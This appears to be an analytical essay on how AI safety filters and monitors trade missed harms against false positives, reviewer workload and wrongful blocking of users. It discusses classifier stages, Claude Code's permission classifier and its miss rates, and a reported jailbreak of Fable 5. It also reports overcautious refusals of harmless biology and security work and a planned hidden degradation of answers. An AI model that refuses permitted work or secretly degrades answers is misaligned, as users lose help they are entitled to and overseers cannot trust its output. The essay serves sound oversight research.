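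In Claude Code, the agent learns why the classifier blocked an action and looks for another way to do the task. The user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average. With only the first stage, they would reach 20 after about 235, and users would soon be answering prompts again.

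A second stage also needs computing power, which limits how good it can be. A separate classifier can add about 25% to the cost of running a model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for cheaper first stages. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the numbers a model has already calculated while processing a prompt. On prompts about biological weapons, the better probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, at almost no extra cost. Retraining only the model's last layer worked slightly better than a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

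When one of these low-compute monitors screened prompts for the largest classifier, compute use fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The pair sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone because the two made different mistakes. The monitor cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones. The pair couldn't catch harmful prompts that the monitor had cleared, but it had fewer false positives for the same recall.

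Cunningham and colleagues did not test their monitors against people trying to defeat them, and they warn that a weak first stage could give attackers an advantage. Monitors that use little compute don't reduce reviewer load by themselves. They make it practical to run a strong second stage, which lets the first stage flag more. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a first stage can have a higher false-positive rate without frustrating users if it escalates flags to a stronger model instead of refusing requests.

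### Sorting flags before people read them

Ranking the flags keeps all of them available but determines which ones reviewers reach first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes how Claude now helps with this at Anthropic. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

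Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, whose errors are unknown. If the stronger classifier finds 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those, the true recall of self-assessment is between 70% and 80%, depending on how many of the remaining harmful conversations it finds. A harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags would count as a false positive.

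At 1%, a million harmless conversations still produce 10,000 flags, about as many as filter A. Anthropic reduces the work by grouping each day's flags by organisation overnight and sending staff the accounts with several high-risk flags, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. The system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Reviewing them all at four minutes each would take about 6,700 hours, but staff need only a sample to decide what to do about the account.

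Grouping works less well for harm that takes only one conversation, because the account may never have enough flags to reach the top of the list. A low priority score could also influence a reviewer who opens the case, since people often defer to a machine's assessment.

In the blog post *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects that the model is judging its own conversation. If a user has manipulated Claude into giving a harmful answer, the same manipulation may affect its assessment. A separate classifier interprets the conversation less well but is not part of it. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that the model's reasoning cannot override. Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer of defence.

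A different kind of ranking puts the flags most likely to be wrong first. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that flag whole runs by AI agents. In four combinations of monitor and test set, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. They trained a model on 40 runs known to be safe in each combination, along with unlabelled alarms, and used it to rank the alarms without dismissing any.

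| Alarms reviewed, of 510 | False alarms found using the monitor's own scores | False alarms found using the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 12 | 22.7 |
| 52 | 24 | 37 |
| 104 | 50 | 65 |

The fractions are averages over three training runs. Because 239 of the 510 alarms were false, a random sample of 27 would include about 13 false ones. The monitors' scores were therefore no better than chance at separating false alarms from real ones. This makes it less likely that a company can safely lower its threshold and have reviewers start with the highest scores.

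The new ranking would help a company release agents that a false alarm had paused, or find out what its monitor gets wrong. A company could also close the top-ranked alarms unread, but closing the top 104 would discard 39 of the 271 real alarms, or 14%, to save 20% of the reviews. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, only 94 of roughly 200 top-ranked alarms were false, so closing them unread would discard more real alarms than false ones. Yan and colleagues advise against using the ranking this way, and the monitor's original decisions still stand.

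### Allowlists and caps

An allowlist names actions that skip the filter. Auto mode, for example, lets Claude read and search files without a check, since neither can change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo a bad edit. These exemptions save time on thousands of routine actions, but the classifier cannot catch a harmful action it never checks. If a tenth of harmful actions are on the allowlist, recall cannot exceed 90%.

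Users' own allowlists are often much broader. Anthropic reports that almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to skip some permission prompts, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. About 5% of all command-line users allowed every shell command outright, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on, which it can do without annoying users because the classifier does the extra checks.

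A cap on flags per reviewer protects the time available for each flag. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, lists the risk that oversight reaches its limit faster than people can intervene. If a company reaches its cap and doesn't slow its agents or hire more reviewers, some flags go unread.

Suppose a company has only 56 reviewers for filter A's 10,094 daily flags. If each reviewer is capped at 90 flags a day, they read half of them. They recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read, so they catch 38 if the flags are in random order. Without the cap, they have two minutes for each flag and, in the square-root model, recognise about 55% of all the harmful conversations, or 52. The cap therefore catches more only if the company can rank the flags so that the half they read contains at least 68% of the harmful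 conversations.

Reviewers could handle more flags in the same hours if each flag took less time to judge. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that tries out a coding agent's command in isolation and gives the approver a short report of its effects. The typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. In one case, a command the user had requested would also have deleted three database tables, and the report showed the database shrinking.

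The approver in these tests was a model, and the report barely changed how long its reviews took. People read much more slowly, so the report might save them more time, but they would also depend on it being complete. Running a command in isolation may not reveal how it would affect other systems.

### A classifier in place of the user

Reviewer load disappears if a classifier makes the decision instead. Claude Code's auto mode has gone furthest in this direction, and it is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Its results depend heavily on the test.

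| Test | Actions it should block | Missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | not reported |
| Anthropic, real oversteps | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (ordinary work) |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 142 | 81% | 19.8% |
| AmPermBench, only actions the classifier checked | 91 | 70% | 31.9% |

Paid testers missed 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, far more than the classifier did. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British safety company, to attack the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

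AmPermBench is an independent test with much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when similar jobs belonged to other people. The researchers listed in advance which targets Claude could touch, and a language model checked each of Claude's 253 actions against that list. A person reviewed 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

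Ji and colleagues say that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests measure different work. AmPermBench deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and more than half of the actions were forbidden. It also counts 93 file edits that the allowlist exempted from the classifier, 51 of which were forbidden. Leaving those edits out lowers the miss rate only to 70%. One kind of task, deleting old files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the rate would be 64%.

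The miss rate alone understates the problem on these tasks, because auto mode did no better overall than blocking at random. It blocked 19.0% of forbidden actions and 19.8% of permitted ones. It did better on job cancellations, blocking 47% of the forbidden ones and 11% of the permitted ones. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 83% of the actions it should have stopped and 0.4% of those it should have allowed. That is a *d′* of about 3.6, better than the competent reviewer in the earlier example.

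This may be because the classifier did not know the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tools' automatic checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule, such as a limit to one person's files, that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

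When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, misses on the same actions fell sharply, and so did wrong blocks.

| | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better with the limits stated, and none of the three proposed a forbidden action when they repeated all 128 tasks. Few remedies reduce misses, false positives and harmful actions together. But the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, and would sometimes forget one. The work moves from judging each action to stating what the agent may do, which is less repetitive but still takes care.

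The results are also uncertain because the sample is small. Claude Code proposed only 24 forbidden actions, and when the researchers ran its checker on the same 24 three times, the checker missed 13, 10 and then 16.

Neither AmPermBench study tested people. A user who knows which jobs are theirs has information the classifier lacks, and might do better on ambiguous tasks than the testers did on obvious dangers. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

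Customer figures cannot establish how well the classifier works. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a 0.4% false-positive rate, about 10% of harmless sessions would also include a block if each had about 26 checked actions.

### Whether better models will end the problem

A better model can catch far more harmful conversations without reducing reviewer load. In a test of self-assessment across four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% with the smallest to 96% with the largest, but the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, 凤凰网 reports. On a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the smallest and largest models would each raise about 10,000 false positives, and precision would rise only from 0.16% to 0.95%. To reduce the load, the company would have to give up some of the gain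 in recall for a lower false-positive rate.

Traffic may grow as fast as error rates fall. If a new model halves the false-positive rate while traffic doubles, reviewers have as many false positives as before. Agents make such growth more likely because one request can lead to hundreds of actions, each needing a check. OpenAI's new image classifier flags 48% fewer images than the older tool, but a rise in uploads of about 92% would cancel that reduction.

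A stronger model is not always a better checker, because it cannot reliably guess a rule that nobody has told it. Yang and colleagues sent the original, ambiguous requests to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which the product treats as a block. Wrong blocks in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

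Better models could also make agents less likely to do harm. Total harm would then fall, but reviewers would still have nearly as many false positives to judge. They would also be more likely to miss the remaining harmful actions, because people miss targets more often when they are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

A second classifier also makes misses harder to see, because a case it clears may never appear in anyone's queue. When people review every flag, a company can check their verdicts or insert test items. In Anthropic's test of 52 oversteps, the second stage cleared five or six actions that the first had correctly flagged. A company that looks only at its queue would see fewer flags and higher precision, and could conclude that the filter had improved when it was missing more.

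Keeping a record of the cleared flags and reading a random sample would expose some of these errors. The second stage behind filter B would clear about 47,650 flags a day, 11 of them harmful. If four or five reviewers read 400 of these a day between them, they would find about three harmful conversations a month. The sample would catch little misuse, but it would be useful for detecting a decline in the second stage's accuracy. If that stage began clearing half of the harmful flags, the monthly count would rise to about 12, assuming reviewers recognised them all.

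Anthropic combined sorting and sampling after discovering that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the chats, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests in which people deliberately attack a model. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

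Flagging and sampling reduced a search of 133 million chats to 92 transcripts, which one person could read in a day or two. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were innocent, up to about a tenth of the 378 they were drawn from could still have been misuse. Reading flagged transcripts also cannot reveal misuse that the model failed to flag. To find that, staff would have to read some of the chats it had passed.

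## Benign blocking, the false positives that fall on users

A company can avoid reviewing flags by blocking every flagged conversation automatically. If the service with filter A did this, it would need none of its 112 reviewers. Each day it would block 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, along with 9,999 harmless ones.

The benign blocking rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses, downgrades or interrupts because of a filter. It equals the filter's false-positive rate only if every flag leads to a block. If flags go to a review queue without affecting users, the benign blocking rate can be zero even when the false-positive rate is high.

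### Refusals, triggers and test sets

A model's training can lead it to refuse harmless requests even without a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these refusals separately from those caused by a filter. The classifiers are Anthropic's filters against help with weapons, trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow. In a test on 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from a public collection of real chats, Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Adjusting the filter could have fixed only about half of the 7% of cases in which users would have gone without an answer.

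Some refusals are also easy to overlook. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, counts only explicit refusals and missing answers in its headline rate. It reports evasive answers separately, including those that address a narrower question, although they may be no more useful to a biologist than a refusal.

A filter's trigger rate, the share of all traffic it flags, includes harmful requests. For filter A it is 1.01%, almost the same as the false-positive rate of 1%, because harmful requests are so rare. But if a tenth of requests about some subject were harmful, the same filter would trigger on 10.4% of them while still blocking only 1% of the harmless ones. Someone has to review a sample of the blocked requests to separate the harmless from the harmful.

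A false-positive rate from a curated test set depends on which harmless items the testers chose. One version of Anthropic's classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary traffic. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A typical user would have far fewer than 26% of their harmless requests blocked, but a chemist could see refusals rise by far more than 0.38 points.

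A test without harmless items can make a filter or model look much better than it is. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry test, the model Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every request about controlled substances and similar designer compounds, but it also refused about 95% of requests about harmless molecules.

### Messages, sessions and users

The benign blocking rate also depends on whether a company counts messages, sessions or users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless messages, and each error is independent of the others.

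| Unit | Calculation | Share with at least one benign block |
|---|---|---|
| One message | – | 0.1% |
| A session of 50 messages | 1 − 0.999^50 | 4.9% |
| A user with 20 such sessions a month | 1 − 0.999^1,000 | 63% |

All three figures describe the same filter, so a company can report the first to sound reassuring, and a critic can report the last.

False positives tend to cluster, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of messages, there is on average one benign block for every 20 sessions of 50 messages. If no session has more than one, 5% of sessions are affected. If the filter instead blocks every message in a few sessions and none elsewhere, only 0.1% of sessions are affected, but the service is useless to those users. A low percentage of affected sessions can therefore hide severe blocking of a few people.

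### Work that comes back as appeals

Automatic blocking saves reviewers' time, but blocked users have to rephrase their requests, look elsewhere or give up. A review takes four minutes, so if the average block takes more than about four minutes of a user's time, users lose more time in total than reviewers save.

A wrongly blocked user loses less if a weaker model answers instead. But this can also lead to more blocks, because a company has a reason to flag more requests when each false positive does less harm. In the loss formula, when a miss is far worse than a false positive, halving the loss from a false positive roughly halves the threshold for flagging a request.

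Some of the review work returns when users appeal. Suppose they appeal 5% of filter A's 10,094 daily blocks, the proportion Cigna expected for its claim denials, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review. Appeals would then take 84 staff hours a day, enough work for 14 people, compared with 112 for the original queue. But about 9,500 harmless conversations would stay blocked each day because nobody appealed. If attackers appealed as often as other users, only about one appeal in 106 would concern a harmful conversation, so staff would have the same difficulty with rare harmful cases as reviewers of the original queue.

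Some users complained about Claude Fable 5 by filing bug reports. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists several from the public page for Claude Code. One user reported false positives on harmless messages, and another could not get help editing a résumé for a job in application security. Someone at Anthropic has to read these reports and work out whether the filter made a mistake. The number of reports would still be a poor guide to how many users had the same trouble and didn't report it.

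Refusals can create review work for customers as well. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. A laboratory that relied on the model would need another way to judge those 94 sequences, whether a filter or the model's training caused the refusals. Error rates calculated from the other 106 do not include this extra work.

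Reducing false positives also requires data about them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave this need as one of its reasons for keeping all traffic for 30 days. Users who wanted fewer wrong blocks therefore had to give up some privacy.

### Published rates for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. The rates have fallen a long way since early 2025, but they don't all measure the same thing.

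| System | What the figure measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025 paper) | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| Improved version (2025 paper) | False positives on Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons version (2025 paper) | Added refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points |
| Last-generation design (2026 paper) | Production traffic refused | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together (2026 paper) | Production traffic refused | 0.038% |
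| Two such classifiers in a row (2026 paper) | Production traffic refused | 0.036% |
| Final system (2026 paper) | Queries flagged in a month of production traffic | 0.050% |

The prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks, but Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rate impractically high. They reduced it partly by giving the classifiers many more examples of harmless requests. Part of the later fall from 1.74% to 0.38 percentage points may have occurred because the final version in that paper covered only chemical weapons. The 0.38 figure is also based on only 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

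*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares its final system's flag rate of 0.05% with an earlier rate of 0.38%. The difference is nearly eightfold, but the rates are not directly comparable because the earlier one is per conversation and the later one is per query. If a query is a single message and errors are independent, a conversation of eight messages would have a 0.4% chance of a flag at the new rate, about the same as before. The earlier rate also excludes requests that Claude would have refused anyway, while the later one includes them.

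The comparison within the 2026 paper is fairer, though the systems guarded different models. The rate there fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final system but were easier to break. Attackers found about nine serious weaknesses per million attempts against each of them and five per million against the final system, though the last figure comes from a single success. The final system's greatest advantage was its cost, which was 3.5% of the last-generation design's.

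The first stage of the final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, 110 times the 0.05% that the system eventually flags. That 0.05% is a trigger rate, which counts any harmful queries as well as benign ones. The benign blocking rate is probably close to it in ordinary traffic, where almost no one asks about weapons. At a million queries a day, that would mean up to 500 wrong blocks.

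### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its filters went far beyond weapons, covering requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. When a filter triggered, the user saw a notice and got an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on.

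Anthropic said the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Executive Brief's headline presented this as how often the model blocked the word "Hello", but the figure covers triggers of every kind. It isn't a false-positive rate either, because it includes real attempts at misuse and counts sessions instead of harmless requests. If sessions averaged 50 messages and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of messages. With ten messages per session, it would be about 0.5%.

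The average also does not show that Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, as the company acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

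Independent testers encountered the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 two ways.

| Test | Score with Opus 4.8's answers included | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a mix of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

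The 37.6-point fall on GPQA Diamond consists of questions that Fable 5's filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The filters therefore blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, and more if Opus 4.8 got any of the blocked ones wrong. Because these are exam questions, probably few of the blocks prevented misuse. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points because few of its tasks touched the blocked subjects.

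Fallbacks reduced the effect, since users who accepted Opus 4.8's answers still scored 93% on these questions. Users would have lost more on long or difficult projects, where the gap between the two models is larger.

Anthropic was this cautious mainly because it wanted to release the model quickly. Refining the biology filter first would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. But misuse could be catastrophic, and harmful biology requests can look much like ordinary research. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a filter given only that step might reasonably flag it.

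Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for false positives. The filters deliberately flag requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass exposed nothing uniquely dangerous, and the margin worked as intended. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. The episode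 suggests that companies may tolerate benign blocking because one reported bypass can do what no single interrupted debugging session could, which in this case was to take the model offline for more than two weeks.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a new biology filter that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. It expected students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions to benefit most. The 85% figure includes correct fallbacks, but most of the reduction probably came from harmless requests, since Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches dangerous and ambiguous ones.

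Anthropic had also planned for Fable 5 to give less effective answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. After a day of protests, Anthropic replaced this with a visible fallback. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visible false positives are still preferable, because users can't appeal a block they don't know about, and outside testers could not have measured how often the hidden blocking happened.

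### Who gets blocked

An average benign blocking rate of 0.4% could mean that everyone loses one request in 250. It could also mean that biologists, who make up 1% of users, lose 30% of their requests while everyone else loses 0.1%. If all users send the same number of requests, biologists would account for about three-quarters of the blocked requests.

Real filters also concentrate refusals in particular subjects. The chemical weapons classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points overall but by 3.4 points in chemistry conversations, nine times as much. At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than one session in 20, but Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

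Setting a filter's threshold on ordinary conversations does not prevent it from flagging harmless scientific requests. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted a probe and separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of the same everyday chats, but the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. Two filters that flag everyday chats at the same rate can therefore affect scientists differently, so a company has to test scientific requests separately. Larger classifiers may help, since Sharma and colleagues found that such classifiers generally made fewer errors on difficult chemistry questions at a fixed level of robustness.

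A better classifier won't help people whose work Anthropic has decided to block. In its description of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, where a specialist breaks into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. It allows many requests in the third category, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. The fourth category is harmless work, such as debugging and log analysis, where Anthropic regards any block as a false positive.

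An authorised penetration test is a harmless request, like the toxicology student's question about nerve agents, so blocking it is a benign trigger and counts toward the benign blocking rate. These rules don't class the block as a classifier error, because the filter worked as Anthropic intended. A company that counted only classifier errors could report a very low rate while blocking every penetration tester who used its model.

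The August update left a similar gap in biology. Fable 5 still transferred requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, by then to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist could therefore have seen almost no reduction, despite the 85% average.

There is less evidence about AI safety researchers. Fortune reports that some of them joined the protests against the hidden limits on AI development requests, and Interconnects argues that such limits would affect people who study models outside the leading companies. Neither source measures how many requests the limits blocked. Research on jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities probably triggers filters unusually often, since it involves the material that filters target.

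Blocking a vaccine researcher or a network defender can also make the public less safe, because their work protects against the harms the filter is meant to prevent. The loss formula leaves this out if the company estimates the loss from a false positive by how much it annoys an average user.

Anthropic has responded by approving people instead of requests. Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The arrangement continues with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for the less restricted Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes.

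Verification brings back some human review, but staff judge each applicant once instead of judging every flag. If an organisation's 50 biologists would each trigger ten false positives a month, approving the organisation once could prevent up to 6,000 a year. Verification also gives staff information that no classifier can get from a prompt, such as where the applicant works and whether a client has authorised a test. Students, independent researchers and people between jobs may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate, and those who can't will still face the stricter filter.

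## Whether safety reports should include reviewer load and benign blocking by default

A virologist choosing between two AI services would want to know how often each one blocks harmless questions about viruses, and a bank about to receive Anthropic's Safety Cases would want to know how many analysts to assign to them. Developers could work out much of this from their own records, but they rarely publish it. Under default reporting, they would publish each figure or give a reason for leaving it out.

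### What developers report now

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Many of the rates in these cards come from prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful output. For example, OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports that between 1.5% and 3.3% of test prompts in two policy areas led to an unsafe image. OpenAI notes that these results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts. A test made up of attacks measures how often safeguards fail, but measuring the false-positive rate requires harmless requests.

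OpenAI's November 2026 model card for its child-safety classifier explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, according to ROOST, a group that builds open-source safety tools. The card also reports weaker results on images of the youngest children and says that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST argues that organisations need such information to plan how many reviewers to hire.

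Two companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, but their rates can't be compared. The 72% rate from fal is the share of the most strongly flagged images that were confirmed, while invideo AI said that one in four of all flagged cases led to a ban, Newsroom America reports. Neither rate shows how many flags the reviewers handled or how long they spent on each.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, the monitors check every extended-thinking response from common agent tools, 25% of the more consequential actions by coding agents, and 0.2% of most other traffic in which Claude uses tools. A second stage removes likely false positives, and researchers then read about 50 agent runs a week.

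Reviewing 50 runs at half an hour each would take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. The load could be this light because the monitors are precise, the second stage discards too much, or the monitors read so little. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk occurred in traffic of which monitors read only 0.2%. A report that gives reviewer load should therefore also give the share of traffic monitored.

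Companies sometimes publish flag volumes after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. Human review at four minutes each would have taken about 613,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found no cases as serious as the four the company already knew about.

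| Published figure | Value | What a reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries flagged by Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers | 0.050% | How many of the flagged queries were harmless |
| Transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search for incidents | 9.2 million of 481 million | How many relevant transcripts the first scan missed |
| Agent runs that Anthropic's researchers read | about 50 a week | Minutes spent on each, and how many showed a real problem |
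| High-confidence flags that fal's reviewers confirmed | 72% | How often the reviewers were right |
| Dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped | 13.6% | How often the testers refused harmless commands |

Only the last row measures how well people detect harm, and Anthropic published that result in a product announcement for Claude Code rather than in a safety report.

The reporting provisions in the main laws and codes on advanced AI do not specifically cover false-positive rates, flag volumes, reviewer numbers or reviewer accuracy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework, and incident reports within 72 hours. Under the EU's voluntary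 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, developers of the most capable models should describe their safety measures and the measures' limitations to the EU's AI Office. A developer could mention an overloaded review team as a limitation under the EU code, but it would have no standard figure to report.

### Moderators, control rooms and a sepsis alert

Among reporting rules in other fields, the closest to one for safety filters is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social networks, marketplaces and other online intermediaries. Article 15 requires all but the smallest companies to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of any automated moderation, along with the number of user complaints, the median time taken to decide them and the number of decisions the company reversed.

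Article 42 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report every six months how many people moderate content in each official EU language, what qualifications and training those people have, and how accurate the automated tools are in each language.

A regulator has already acted on these staffing figures. In May 2024 the European Commission asked the social network X why its moderation team had shrunk by almost 20% since its previous report, and why the number of EU languages covered had fallen from 11 to seven. The Commission had found both changes by comparing X's reports.

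But the act's reporting requirements are a poor measure of reviewer load. Companies must count the posts they remove or restrict on their own initiative, but not the flags from their own filters that moderators dismiss. Reviewing such flags would be almost all the work of filter A's reviewers. The required error rates are also for the automated system, so a platform can comply without testing whether its moderators recognise harmful posts.

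Industrial plants, by contrast, set targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. In the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. EEMUA 191, guidance that a British-based association of equipment users first published in 1999, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly suggests about six alarms an hour for each operator and treats about 12 as the most an operator can manage.

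If filter A had 120 reviewers working six hours a day, each would judge 14 flags an hour, slightly above the American maximum for plant operators. With filter B, each would judge about 70, more than one a minute. The comparison is rough because operators have to run the plant while answering alarms, whereas reviewers have no other task. A safety team would have to find its own limit by testing how detection changes with load.

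These standards specify what a plant should measure but don't require it to publish the results, so an AI company could adopt a limit for each reviewer without any public reporting. Outsiders would have to trust the company to keep to it.

The third precedent is a test that outsiders ran because hospitals could learn too little from the seller's own figures. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alert from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the alert's model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but in this test the figure was 63%.

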